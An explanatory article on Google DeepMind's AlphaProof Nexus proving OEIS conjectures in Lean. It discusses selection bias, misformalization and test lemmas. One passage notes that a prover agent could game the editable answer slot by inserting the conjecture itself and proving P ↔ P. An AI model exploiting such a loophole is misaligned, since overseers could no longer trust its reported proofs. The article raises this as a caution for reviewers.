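# AlphaProof Nexus and the 44 open OEIS conjectures it proved

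## The encyclopedia, the proof assistant and the result of May 2026

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs a computer can check. In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that it had proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences. Each proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose software checks every step of an argument. The conjectures are often informal remarks left under a list of numbers, so the 44 proofs establish formal versions of them, which may not match the original remarks exactly.

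### What an OEIS entry contains

The mathematician Neil Sloane began collecting integer sequences in 1964. By late 2024 the collection held more than 378,000 of them and had about 11,000 citations, according to a fundraising banner on the OEIS page for *A309160*. Every sequence has its own page and an identifier, called an A-number, which is an A followed by six digits. Many people who arrive at a sequence such as 1, 2, 5, 8, 15 while working on another problem type it into the encyclopedia to find out what else it counts.

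Those five numbers are the first terms of Layman's *A051293* (1999), in which a(n) is the number of nonempty subsets of {1, ..., n} whose elements have an integer average. For n = 3 there are seven nonempty subsets. The singletons {1}, {2} and {3} qualify, as do {1,3} and {1,2,3}, which both average 2. The other two, {1,2} and {2,3}, average 1.5 and 2.5, so a(3) = 5.

For n = 4 there are fifteen nonempty subsets. All four singletons qualify. Of the six pairs, only {1,3} and {2,4} do, because two numbers have a whole average only when both are odd or both are even. Among the triples, {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} qualify, while {1,2,4} and {1,3,4} add up to 7 and 8, which are not divisible by 3. The full set adds up to 10 and averages 2.5, so it does not qualify. Therefore a(4) = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. This can be checked against the OEIS sequence *A082550*, which counts only the qualifying sets whose largest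 element is n. It starts 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, so its running totals are 1, 2, 5, 8, 15, and the fourth matches a(4).

The page for A051293 gives the first 36 terms and links to a table of 3,332. Below the terms, it has comments, links, formulas, a worked example (the same eight subsets for n = 4), programs in four computer languages, cross-references to related sequences and the name of the person who submitted the entry, John W. Layman. Other people have since added to it, and most additions carry a name and a date. Robert G. Wilson v extended the list of terms in 2002, Alois Heinz contributed a program in 2019, and Chai Wah Wu added another in 2023.

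Anyone with a registered account can propose a sequence or an addition. Volunteer editors review it before it appears, and the page is then marked "approved". This review is less strict than the refereeing of a journal article, and mistakes get through. In 2006 Reinhard Zumkeller added to the page a formula linking the two sequences above, A082550(n) = a(n+1) − a(n). The formula fails at n = 2, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 5 − 2 = 3. The index on the left should be n+1. A human reader sees at once what Zumkeller meant, but a literal translation of his line into a formal language would be false.

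### From a list of terms to a conjecture

Comments on OEIS pages vary in how well supported they are, and some include a proof. On *A125297*, for example, Michael Branicky wrote "Claim", stated a property of the sequence, and proved it in the lines below. Properties of A051293 have also been proved, including one from Problem A3 of the 2002 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, which asked contestants to show that a(n) is odd exactly when n is odd. The solution in PraSe's *63rd Putnam 2002* starts by reflecting each set, replacing each element k with n+1−k. A shorter proof takes each set with an integer average m, except {m} itself, and adds m if it is missing or removes it if it is there. The average stays at m, so these sets form pairs, such as {1,3} and {1,2,3}, and only the n singletons are left over.

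Other comments are guesses, and their writers label them so. On 20 October 2002, four days after Wilson had extended the list of terms, Benoit Cloitre added this one to A051293:

a(n) = (2ⁿ⁺¹/n) · (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵ + o(1/n⁵))

The last symbol stands for an error that shrinks faster than 1/n⁵ as n grows. The factor in front is easy to motivate. There are 2ⁿ subsets, a typical one has about n/2 elements, and the sum of k numbers is divisible by k roughly one time in k. So about 2ⁿ divided by n/2 of the subsets should qualify, which is 2ⁿ⁺¹/n. The interesting part is the bracket, which corrects this rough estimate. Dividing the listed terms by 2ⁿ⁺¹/n shows how well it does:

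| n | a(n) | a(n) divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹/n | Cloitre's bracket, without the error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 238 | 1.16211 | 1.15591 |
| 20 | 111,164 | 1.06014 | 1.05976 |
| 30 | 74,251,094 | 1.03728 | 1.03726 |

With enough terms, one can read off the numerators one at a time. Subtracting 1 from the ratio and multiplying by n gives a result that approaches 1. Subtracting that 1 and multiplying by n again gives a result that approaches 3. The numerators found this way, 1, 1, 3, 13, 75, 541, are the start of OEIS sequence A000670, which counts the ways to rank n items when ties are allowed. Cloitre named that sequence in his comment and conjectured that the match continues indefinitely, but he gave no derivation. A longer table could not have replaced one, because the formula describes what happens as n grows without limit and any table is finite.

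His comment also has a slip of the kind that matters later. In the version for arbitrarily many terms, the error term stands outside the product with 2ⁿ⁺¹/n. Read literally, that would require the total error to shrink to nothing, whereas the first omitted term alone, multiplied by 2ⁿ⁺¹/n, grows without bound. The five-term version above has its brackets in the right place, and it is the one that AlphaProof Nexus proved. (Tsoukalas and colleagues date the conjecture to 2002 in one place and to 2022 in another; Cloitre's signature settles it.)

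The conjecture was more than 23 years old when it was proved, but age is a poor guide to difficulty here. Tsoukalas and colleagues think it unlikely that this problem, or the other OEIS conjecture whose proof they wrote out in full, had received much attention. Several good mathematicians may have tried and failed to prove an open OEIS conjecture, or nobody may have tried, and readers can seldom tell which from its page.

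### Lean

Lean is a proof assistant. People write definitions, statements and proofs in it as code, and the software checks the proofs. Here is a complete theorem that adding a natural number to itself gives an even number.

```lean
theorem twice_is_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k : ℕ, n + n = 2 * k := by
  use n
  ring
```

The first line contains a name and then the statement that for every natural number n there is a natural number k such that n + n = 2k. The proof comes after the word `by` and consists of tactics, which are commands that each carry out a step. As they run, Lean keeps track of the goal, which is whatever remains to be proved. At first the goal is the whole statement. The tactic `use n` substitutes n for k, so the goal becomes n + n = 2 * n. The tactic `ring` proves this by routine algebra, which leaves no goals and completes the proof.

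If the last line had been `sorry` instead of `ring`, the file would still have compiled, with a warning. `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. It lets someone write down the main steps of a long argument, check that they fit together, and fill in the details later. Tsoukalas and colleagues use the term "proof sketch" for a Lean file that may still contain such gaps. Every OEIS conjecture entered their system as a minimal sketch, with the necessary definitions, the statement, and a `sorry` in place of the proof. The system had to replace the `sorry` with a proof without changing the statement.

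Tactics can be elaborate programs, so they can have bugs. But a tactic has to produce a fully detailed proof, which a separate and much smaller program, the kernel, checks against the rules of Lean's logic. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. One therefore has to trust the kernel and a few standard axioms, but not the tactics or whoever wrote the proof. Not having to trust the author makes Lean appealing for work with language models. Their prose proofs can contain subtle errors that only an expert will find, with effort, and one error early in a long argument can invalidate everything after it. If the same model writes its proof in Lean, the kernel either accepts or rejects it.

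Hardly anyone using Lean starts from bare logic. Mathlib, a large library built by Lean's users, supplies the integers, finite sets, prime numbers, polynomials, limits and many theorems about them. Even `use` and `ring` in the example come from it. Stating Cloitre's conjecture requires finite subsets, sums, divisibility and a precise meaning for the o(1/n⁵) at the end, all of which Mathlib provides.

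Scientific American's *Mathematicians' Newest Assistants Are Artificially Intelligent* described the advantage of writing mathematics in Lean as "It's never wrong". That is fair for the deduction, apart from the remote possibility of a bug in the kernel. A proof that passes with no `sorry` and no extra axioms establishes the formal statement exactly as written in the file, under the file's definitions. But the kernel cannot check whether that statement matches the English sentence on the OEIS page, which a person or a program had to translate into Lean.

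A051293 shows how easily the translation can go wrong. In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down, so 3 / 2 is 1. A hasty definition might use this division to average each subset and count the subset if the result is a natural number. Since the result is always a natural number, every nonempty subset would qualify, and the sequence would run 1, 3, 7, 15 instead of 1, 2, 5, 8. The kernel would still accept any valid proof about this other sequence. Such an error is called a misformalization. Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026), in *KI in der Mathematik*, a German briefing for journalists, make the same point about AI provers in general, noting that if the translation is wrong, the system may solve a different problem from the intended one. Comparing the first few terms of the two sequences catches some of these errors, and Tsoukalas and colleagues built a check of that kind into their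 run.

### The result and its publication

AlphaProof Nexus is a framework in which Google's Gemini language model writes Lean files and revises them using the compiler's error messages until no `sorry` remains. DeepMind ran the framework's full-featured agent on the OEIS conjectures. This agent can also call on AlphaProof, the company's earlier Lean prover, to close small goals, and it runs an evolutionary search over a shared pool of unfinished proofs.

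AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the 492 conjectures it attempted, or just under 9 percent. Gemini selected the 492 from a larger set, so they are not a random sample of the open conjectures in the OEIS. Gemini also translated them into Lean. The 44 include only proofs for which people confirmed that the Lean statement was correct and that nobody had proved the conjecture before.

Tsoukalas and colleagues gave more space to the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand open questions. The same agent solved 9 of the 353 that volunteers had already written in Lean, or about 2.5 percent, and two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The higher success rate on the OEIS conjectures does not show that they are three or four times easier, because DeepMind attempted every Erdős problem that had a Lean statement but had Gemini select OEIS conjectures partly for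 their suitability for automated proof. The main text covers the OEIS run in one paragraph, and the supplement contains a note on the selection and two written-out proofs, including that of Cloitre's formula.

The preprint went online on 21 May 2026, and a revised version followed on 8 June. The journal *Science* published the peer-reviewed article in October. The OEIS figure appears unchanged, since Zhang (2026), in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, a report on the journal article for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, also gives 44 of 492. DeepMind has put the Lean proofs in a public repository, so anyone with Lean can recheck them. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, points out in the briefing by Schmitt and colleagues that AlphaProof Nexus itself is not publicly available, so outsiders cannot repeat the search.

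## Choosing which conjectures to try

Tsoukalas and colleagues began with a corpus of 2,649 open OEIS conjectures and prompted Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous, and promising for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then translated the 500 into Lean. A Lean upgrade broke eight of the translations, and DeepMind's full-featured agent attempted the remaining 492, or 19 percent of the corpus. The supplement describes the selection in three sentences and does not explain how DeepMind assembled the corpus or how many open conjectures the corpus left out.

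### How the criteria change the success rate

Asking Gemini for good candidates for automated proof raises the success rate most directly, because it selects for the outcome that the run then measures. A drug trial would have the same problem if doctors enrolled only the patients they expected to recover. The size of the increase depends on how well Gemini can judge from a conjecture's statement whether the agent could prove it. Running the agent on a random sample of the rejected conjectures would help measure this, but Tsoukalas and colleagues report no such test.

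The demand for non-trivial problems has the opposite effect, since it removes the easiest ones, but it did not remove them all. On A385391, Michel Marcus and Juri-Stepan Gerasimov conjectured in 2025 that six particular terms are 1, 2, 6, 30, 210 and 2310, the first six products of consecutive primes. Each term is defined as the smallest number with a certain property, so a computer can settle the conjecture by testing every number up to 2310. A general-purpose language model later proved it this way, according to Adamczewski (2026). *OEIS OPEN*, the paper reporting this proof, describes a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built from the same 492 statements.

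The effect of the preference for interesting problems is harder to judge. Interesting problems may attract more attempts, in which case those still open would tend to be hard. But a pattern can also be interesting because there seems to be a reason behind it, and a proof can use that reason. People have long chosen OEIS conjectures by taste. Stephan (2004), in *Prove or Disprove*, scanned the database by computer for unnoticed patterns. He published only the conjectures that "seemed the most surprising" to him, which is a different criterion from provability. He used the rest to improve OEIS entries.

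Leaving out famous problems should raise the success rate, because problems often become famous after many people have failed to solve them. But obscure conjectures can be just as hard. In 2012 Zhi-Wei Sun, a number theorist in Nanjing, conjectured in OEIS entry A219055 that every even number above 8,012 can be written as p + q, and every odd number above 15,727 as p + 2q, where p is larger than q and p, q, p − 6 and q + 6 are all prime. Proving this is at least as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because the even case of Sun's conjecture implies Goldbach's for numbers above 8,012 and a computer can check the rest.

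The 492 do include a much easier statement from that page, which says that if Sun's conjecture is true, then so are Goldbach's and two other well-known conjectures. A general-purpose model proved this implication for about $4. A single OEIS page can therefore contain both a nearly hopeless problem and one that is cheap to solve, so the difficulty depends on which statement is selected.

### Why 8.9 percent is not the rate for the OEIS

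The agent's success rate of 8.9 percent can't be assumed to hold for the whole corpus of 2,649, because the 492 conjectures it tried were not a random sample of that corpus. Adamczewski later drew a random sample of 100 from the 492 to make a cheaper benchmark, and he uses results on the 100 to estimate what a model would score on all 492. Sun's conjectures make up 36 percent of the 100 and 37 percent of the 492, as expected of a random sample.

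Dividing by the size of the corpus gives 44/2,649, or 1.7 percent. This is the share of the corpus that the run proved. It is not a success rate either, because it treats 2,157 conjectures as failures when the agent never tried them. The result of a run on the whole corpus would have depended mostly on those conjectures, as some hypothetical cases show:

| Success rate on the 2,157 untried conjectures | Total proved | Share of the corpus |
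|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44 | 1.7% |
| 2.5%, as on the Erdős problems | 99 | 3.7% |
| 8.9%, as on the 492 | 237 | 8.9% |
| 20% | 475 | 17.9% |

Even the last row is possible, because Gemini presumably rejected some conjectures for being famous and others for being trivial, and the agent might have proved most of the trivial ones. DeepMind does not report how many conjectures Gemini rejected for each reason.

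In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) describe the public collection of Lean statements from which DeepMind took its Erdős problems. They ran AlphaProof Nexus on a fixed set of 100 open statements from the collection, and it solved none. At a success rate of 8.9 percent, it would solve about nine on average, and the chance of solving none would be less than one in 10,000. But these runs had a modest budget, so the choice of problems may not explain the whole gap.

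The Erdős run also had a selection effect. The 353 problems with Lean statements came from a catalogue of more than 1,200, and Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that this favours problems that are easy to express in Lean. This is still less selective than asking a model which problems look provable.

The eight conjectures lost to the Lean upgrade matter much less, because the rate on the full 500 would be 8.8 percent if the agent had failed on all eight and 10.4 percent if it had proved them all. Such losses are common because Mathlib changes from one release to the next. An upgrade can also change what a statement means, or add a theorem to Mathlib that makes a problem easier, without breaking any file. Firsching and colleagues therefore publish frozen versions of their collection, each tied to one version of Lean. When they find a mistake in a frozen version, they correct it only in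 the next one.

The reported success rate of 44 out of 492 is also slightly too low in one respect. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe a manual review of the conjectures their agent proved, but not of the other 448, and some of those have faulty Lean statements. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, Adamczewski (2026) told a mailing list of OEIS contributors that he had used the 492 statements without checking them. Antti Karttunen replied that the statement of his own conjecture, for A379240, had mixed up two sequences. Faulty statements and problems already solved elsewhere could not count among the 44 but stayed in the 492, and removing them would raise the rate.

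### Who posed the 492, and how much notice they had

The 492 conjectures concern 444 sequences. To find out who proposed each conjecture and when, Adamczewski downloaded the sequences' OEIS records with their revision histories. He then had the language model GPT-5.5 match each Lean statement to the sentence it formalizes and identify who proposed it, rather than who only edited or checked the entry. This produced a proposer for 488 conjectures and a date for 489. The model rated about 90% of its extractions (443) as high-confidence.

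The dates show roughly how long each conjecture had been open. They nearly always record when the text entered the database, which may not be when its author wrote it. Cloitre's conjecture on A051293, one of the older ones, appears under 2003, although he signed it in October 2002. Paul Barry's conjecture that every term of A103311 is a Fibonacci number, apart from its sign, dates from 2005. Aspen Meissner proposed an upper bound for the terms of A048153 in 2025, so that conjecture had been open for less than a year and a half when DeepMind's preprint appeared. Being open for such a short time is very little evidence that a conjecture is difficult.

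Adamczewski counted 127 proposers. Sun accounts for 37 percent of the conjectures, or about 180, while the others average between two and three each. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on his style of conjecture. If the success rate on his problems changes by ten percentage points, the overall rate changes by 3.7 points. In a forum discussion about adding Sun's conjectures to Formal Conjectures (Stephan, Dillies and Firsching, 2026, *Zhi-Wei Sun collection*), Firsching noted that the OEIS has hundreds of them and called them "of varying quality".

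Other proposers contributed families of closely related conjectures. In 2022 and 2023 Peter Bala conjectured, for at least four of the sequences (A141057, A361883, A364173 and A364176), that a(npʳ) and a(npʳ⁻¹) differ by a multiple of p³ʳ for every prime p ≥ 5. He also made two conjectures about which powers of a prime divide the terms of A129365, and the later proofs of both start from the same formula. A method that works for one member of a family will often work for another, so successes and failures come in clusters. Results on the 492 conjectures are therefore weaker evidence about an agent than results on 492 unrelated ones would be.

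To estimate how much attention the conjectures had received, Adamczewski counted the links and references on each sequence's OEIS page, leaving out internal items such as tables of terms. He found none for 47 percent of the conjectures. He also searched the full texts in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works, for mentions of each sequence. Other disciplines use identifiers that look like A-numbers, so he accepted a bare A-number only in four fields of mathematics and computing. Elsewhere, he also required the word "OEIS" or the page's web address. Both counts exclude references to DeepMind's own results, which had begun to appear on OEIS pages.

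These counts measure attention to sequences, and a much-cited sequence can have a conjecture that nobody has read. A001359 lists the smaller prime in each pair of twin primes, which have a large literature. Its conjecture in the set, proposed by Thomas Ordowski and Robert Israel in 2016, gives a rule for when the factorial of a prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by the next prime. A paper on twin primes can cite A001359 without addressing that question.

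The error can also go the other way, because an entry with no references may contain a conjecture that somebody worked on for months without publishing, or one that also appeared in a journal article the OEIS page does not list. Firsching mentions that some of Sun's conjectures have been published in papers. Adamczewski concludes only that most of the 492 have probably received little attention, which seems right. The 47 percent supports that conclusion, but it does not measure the share of conjectures that nobody had tried.

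### What to record

Anyone who assembles such a set should publish every conjecture attempted, including the failures. Adamczewski points out that several well-known announcements of AI solving open problems leave this out, so readers cannot work out a success rate or an average cost. DeepMind released its 492 Lean statements, which let him run other models on them. Publishing the rejected conjectures as well would let someone try a random sample of them and measure how much the selection had raised or lowered the success rate.

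A full record would include the exact selection prompt and the version of the model that received it. DeepMind's supplement prints the prompts for its proving and rating agents, some of them condensed, but only paraphrases the request that produced the list of 500. Small changes in wording could change the selection. For example, a model might take "not famous" to exclude only the Goldbach conjecture itself, or also every conjecture that would imply it. Since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the record would also include whether the list came from one run or several.

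Each conjecture also needs some evidence that it is open. An OEIS page may still call a statement a conjecture only because nobody has updated the page. Firsching and colleagues froze a set of 100 open statements for testing and have since reclassified 17 as solved, including three whose answers were already in the literature. A useful entry would give the revision of the OEIS page that the selector read, the date and terms of the literature search, and any partial results found. The search should cover the statement and its proposer as well as the A-number, because a paper can prove a conjecture without mentioning the OEIS. It should also cover the whole list before the run, because if people check only the conjectures that the agent proves, solved problems will remain among the failures.

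## Stating a conjecture in Lean and testing the statement

DeepMind used an AI model to translate the selected conjectures into Lean, a process called autoformalization. To guard against mistranslation, Tsoukalas and colleagues made their agent prove test lemmas before attempting each conjecture. These lemmas state that the formal definition gives the first few terms of the sequence.

### Translating A051293

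A translator has to decide which claim to state before writing any Lean. Cloitre's comment on Layman's sequence A051293 gives an expansion with an arbitrary number m of correction terms, and also writes it out for five. DeepMind's agent proved the five-term version, which does not by itself show that the pattern continues for every m.

A literal translation of the general version would have been false, even with the misplaced error term moved back inside the brackets. The general formula includes the terms up to 1/nᵐ and requires the remainder to shrink faster than 1/nᵐ⁺¹. But the first omitted term is a constant times 1/nᵐ⁺¹ (4683/n⁶ for m = 5). The exponent in the error should be m, as in the five-term version.

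The file below states the five-term version. It is an illustration, not DeepMind's own file, which may look different.

```lean
import Mathlib
open Filter Asymptotics

-- the sequence
def a (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 n).powerset.filter
    (fun S => S.Nonempty ∧ S.card ∣ ∑ k ∈ S, k)).card

-- test lemmas
theorem a_one   : a 1 = 1 := by sorry
theorem a_two   : a 2 = 2 := by sorry
theorem a_three : a 3 = 5 := by sorry
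theorem a_four  : a 4 = 8 := by sorry

-- the conjecture
theorem cloitre :
    (fun n : ℕ => (a n : ℝ) * (n : ℝ) / 2 ^ (n + 1)
      - (1 + 1 / (n : ℝ) + 3 / (n : ℝ) ^ 2 + 13 / (n : ℝ) ^ 3
           + 75 / (n : ℝ) ^ 4 + 541 / (n : ℝ) ^ 5))
    =o[atTop] (fun n : ℕ => 1 / (n : ℝ) ^ 5) := by
  sorry
```

The definition uses `powerset` to form all subsets of {1, ..., n}, which is written `Finset.Icc 1 n`. It then counts the nonempty subsets whose size divides their sum. A set has an integer average exactly when its size divides its sum, so the definition needs no division and avoids the rounding problem described earlier.

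The four test lemmas take their values from the OEIS page and are usually easy to prove, because Lean can list the subsets and count. The last theorem states that the difference between a(n)/(2ⁿ⁺¹/n) and Cloitre's bracket shrinks faster than 1/n⁵ as n grows. Mathlib's notation for this is `=o[atTop]`. Writing `(n : ℝ)` makes Lean treat n as a real number, so that 1/n is a fraction.

### Letting the agent answer True or False

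With a file like this one, an agent can prove the conjecture but not disprove it. If the conjecture were false, the agent would search until its budget ran out. DeepMind avoided this by making one small part of the statement editable. Adamczewski describes the target theorem as an equivalence between the conjecture and a truth value that the agent chooses.

For a conjecture P, the agent can prove either `answer(True) ↔ P` or `answer(False) ↔ P`. In Lean, `True` is a proposition that always holds and `False` is one that never holds, so proving the first equivalence proves P and proving the second disproves it. Within the statement, markers in the file allow edits only inside the parentheses.

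Tsoukalas and colleagues show such a file for Erdős problem 125, which asks whether a certain set of integers has positive lower density (roughly, whether the set's share of the integers up to N stays above some fixed positive number as N grows). One sketch of the proof has `True` in the slot and another has `False`, so the search could pursue both answers. The agent proved that the lower density is 0, which makes the answer `False`.

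The slot accepts any proposition, so an agent could fill it with P itself and prove P ↔ P, which is true whatever P is. Anyone reading such a proof should check that the slot contains only `True` or `False`. The collection that supplied the Erdős files has since dropped the slot for yes-or-no questions. Its files now state P directly, or the negation of P once someone has shown that P is false, according to *Formal Conjectures*. Firsching and colleagues made this change to better support external proof checkers. If a question asks for a number, such as the smallest n with some property, a solver still has to supply the number and prove that it is right.

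### What test lemmas catch and miss

Small changes to the illustrative file show which mistakes the four test lemmas would expose:

| Change to the file | a(1) to a(4) | Test lemmas | Cloitre's conjecture in the changed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 5, 8 | Pass | True |
| Averages rounded down | 1, 3, 7, 15 | Fail | False |
| Empty set allowed | 2, 3, 6, 9 | Fail | True |
| Subsets of {0, ..., n} | 2, 5, 8, 15 | Fail | False |
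| Subsets of {0, ..., n−1} | 1, 2, 5, 8 | Pass | True |
| Bracket computed in natural numbers | 1, 2, 5, 8 | Pass | False |

The empty set would qualify because its size and sum are both 0, and in Lean 0 divides 0. Every term would then be too large by one. That error is too small to affect the expansion, so the conjecture would still be true, but the test lemmas would fail. Using {0, ..., n−1} instead of {1, ..., n} lowers every average by exactly 1, so the counts don't change.

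The last change, computing the fractions in the bracket as natural numbers, is the dangerous one. Lean rounds the fractions down, so the whole bracket equals 1 from n = 4 onwards. All four test lemmas still pass because the definition of the sequence is correct, but the conjecture now leaves out every correction term and is false. An agent could put `False` in the slot and prove it, and the kernel would accept the proof even though the disproved statement is different from Cloitre's conjecture.

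Test lemmas check only the definition. They cannot detect errors in the conjecture, which is usually where a wrong quantifier, a wrong range for n or a reference to the wrong second sequence appears. For conjectures of the form "for every n", a translator could also test the statement at the first few values of n, including 0. This would not work for Cloitre's conjecture, which describes only what happens as n grows without limit.

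Checking a few terms may also not be enough to catch a wrong definition. The OEIS's *A129251* counts the distinct primes p for which pᵖ divides n. Since 2² = 4, its first terms are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. A definition that gives 1 for multiples of 4 and 0 for everything else first fails at n = 27, which is 3³. A definition that gives 1 whenever at least one such prime exists, and 0 otherwise, first fails at n = 108, which is divisible by both 4 and 27, so test lemmas for the first 107 terms would not expose the error.

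### Two faulty statements among the 492

In August 2026, within a day of Adamczewski's message to SeqFan, the OEIS contributors' mailing list, readers found that two "disproofs" from Epoch AI's runs did not refute the original conjectures.

D. S. McNeil reported one of them. An OEIS contributor had conjectured that a(n) exists for every positive integer n. The Lean statement covered every natural number, which in Lean includes 0. The model disproved the statement by taking n = 0, where the term does not exist. A correct translation would have begun `∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →` instead of `∀ n : ℕ,`. Test lemmas for a(1), a(2) and a(3) pass in both versions.

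A plain-English summary published with the disproof mentioned the problem and included a warning that the argument did not refute the conjecture for positive n. McNeil was amused that the AI had recognised its own misformalization. Adamczewski explained that several AI systems were involved. One had translated the conjecture into Lean for DeepMind, a second had to settle the Lean statement as it stood, and a third had summarised the proof with the OEIS entry as background. The third system identified the discrepancy, so comparing the Lean statement with the OEIS entry before the run might have caught it too. McNeil proposed listing results on misformalized statements separately from real proofs and disproofs.

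The other case was Karttunen's conjecture for A379240. Its Lean statement used A129251 in place of A376418, so the disproof concerned the wrong sequence. Test lemmas for A379240 alone might not reveal such a mix-up. Test lemmas for the second sequence would help only if the translator took the expected values from the page for A376418. A translator who had opened the page for A129251 by mistake would copy both the definition and the values from it, so the tests would pass.

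Both disproofs came from Epoch's later runs, but the faulty statements were DeepMind's. Neither conjecture should be among the 44, since DeepMind counted a conjecture only after people had confirmed that its Lean statement was correct.

Nobody has published a count of the faulty statements among the 492. Adamczewski thinks most of the 492 are probably fine. But when he ran one model's accepted proofs through a second checking program, the program did not confirm the proofs for five conjectures. The Lean files for those five had what he calls an unusual defect.

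### Low cost as a warning sign

Adamczewski advised the list to be sceptical of any conjecture that a model had settled for less than $5. McNeil's example had cost about $1 and Karttunen's less. Adamczewski's impression was that conjectures costing more than a few dollars to settle had a good chance of being correctly translated into Lean.

The rule makes sense because a mistake in translation often makes the statement easy to settle, for example with a counterexample at 0, and a model that finds it can stop almost at once. The conjecture's reputation also matters, since a $1 proof may be genuine if nobody had tried the question but is much more suspicious if specialists consider it hard.

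As a filter, though, the rule would discard good results. The average cost of a settled conjecture in the full Epoch runs was between $6 and $10, depending on the model, and some cost more than $40, so many must have cost less than $5. A model proved the implication on Sun's page for about $4, so it would fail the test, although it follows fairly directly from what the conjecture says. The threshold will also need to fall as models become cheaper. The rule works better for deciding which statements a person should read first.

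A high cost doesn't guarantee that the Lean statement matches the conjecture either. If Lean had rounded down the fractions in Cloitre's bracket, a disproof would still have had to show that a(n) exceeds 2ⁿ⁺¹/n by a large enough margin. That requires a nontrivial estimate of a(n), and an agent could spend a lot of money finding one.

### How a machine-checked proof can be wrong

M. F. Hasler, another subscriber, asked how a wrong disproof could pass Lean's verification. If the cause was a badly stated problem, Hasler asked, could any machine-checked proof be invalid because of a tiny mistake in a definition? Hasler pointed out that even basic terms vary in meaning. In French, "positive" includes zero, and some mathematicians require a ring to have a unit while others do not.

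Adamczewski replied that the two statements were misformalized. The disproofs were valid and the kernel had correctly accepted them, but they refuted Lean statements that differed from the conjectures on the OEIS pages.

The answer to Hasler's broader question is therefore yes, but a reader does not have to search the whole proof for the mistake, because only the final statement and the definitions it uses can change what the theorem means. In the illustrative file for A051293, these are the last theorem, the definition of `a`, and Mathlib's definitions of terms such as finite sets, real numbers and little-o notation. The length of the proof and any auxiliary definitions used only within it do not affect the meaning of the result.

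Hasler did not expect errors in Lean's most basic files and worried more about complicated notions built on them. Most OEIS conjectures need few such notions, which reduces the risk. But the A379240 case shows that even a simple definition can define the wrong thing.

### How Formal Conjectures checks its statements

DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection contains 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are solved problems. The rest are supporting statements, many of which test the others. They include 2,144 tests of particular definitions and 608 basic facts about new definitions, which together make up 36.4 percent of the collection.

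The solved problems can also serve as tests. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The Hadamard conjecture says that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians have found one for every such size below 668, the first open case. If a prover disproved one of the known cases, the Lean version would have to contain an error. This tests the statement of the conjecture as well as the definition, whereas checking the first terms of a sequence tests only the definition.

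People with experience in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Before the first release in May 2025, Mathlib maintainers and other outside experts also audited the initial set. Most recent contributors use AI tools to write their statements, and reviewers increasingly use language models to compare the Lean with the source. The project's maintainers also run AlphaProof on new submissions and, periodically, on the whole collection. On inspection, most of the resulting proofs and disproofs turn out to expose misformalizations.

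By the time of the paper, contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations. Firsching and colleagues sort them into those that mistranslate a clear source, those whose source leaves something unstated, and those whose source is itself wrong. McNeil's case belongs to the first group, because the OEIS conjecture included the word "positive". Cloitre's general formula belongs to the third.

The original statement of Erdős problem 125 used the word "density" without specifying which kind. DeepMind's agent first solved a version that used natural density, which exists only when the share of the integers up to n that are in the set approaches a limit as n grows. The maintainers then changed the question to lower density, and the agent solved that version too.

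Two types of translation error account for 83 percent of the 291 fixes, so vague or mistaken sources caused at most 17 percent, or about 50. These figures cover only the errors that people found, and a missing condition that makes a statement false may be easier to find than a subtle change of meaning. Still, hundreds of mistakes got past careful human review, so a single automated translation of the OEIS conjectures probably produced more than a few.

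### How Sequencelib checks its definitions

*Sequencelib* (Moreira and Stubbs, 2026) describes a Lean library that covers far more of the OEIS. It defines more than 25,000 sequences and contains more than 1.6 million theorems about their values, or roughly 64 per sequence. These theorems resemble DeepMind's test lemmas, but there are far more of them, and most are not followed by a conjecture.

In Sequencelib, a contributor labels a Lean function with its A-number and its offset, the index at which the OEIS sequence starts. A Lean function on the natural numbers always has a value at 0, even when the OEIS sequence starts at 1, so Sequencelib ignores values below the offset. But the label does not restrict conjectures, and one that includes n = 0 by mistake will still cover that extra value.

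The software can also generate the value theorems automatically. To do so, it runs the function to find each value and then has Lean prove that the function returns that value. Such a theorem shows that the computation is correct, but not that the function matches the OEIS. Checking the match requires comparing the values with the published terms, and Sequencelib's server has a separate command for this.

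Even that comparison is limited evidence, because most of the 25,000 definitions came from an earlier project by Gauthier and colleagues, in which a computer searched for short programs that reproduce the terms listed in the OEIS. A program found this way matches those terms by design, so checking it against them again cannot confirm that it is right. DeepMind's agent was translating conjectures and definitions written in words, so agreement with the first terms is a more independent check of its work.

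Andrei Zabolotskii raised this problem when Moreira announced the library on SeqFan (*Sequencelib*, 2026). He objected that the project accepted programs as definitions whenever it had found no counterexample. For several sequences with few known terms, he saw no reason to expect the programs to be correct, and he thought the one for A105062 was almost certainly wrong. He also noted that A003860 is finite, so a function that keeps producing values after its last term cannot be right. Moreira responded by adding a "low confidence" tag for sequences that have few known values and that the OEIS marks as hard or in need of more terms. He said the project might later remove or replace some of these definitions.

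## Searching for a proof

Once the conjecture and its test lemmas are in a Lean file, the full-featured agent works on it in episodes. In each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro takes an unfinished proof from a shared database, edits it, and returns a new version for later episodes to build on. In DeepMind's standard setup, ten copies of Gemini do this in parallel.

### One episode

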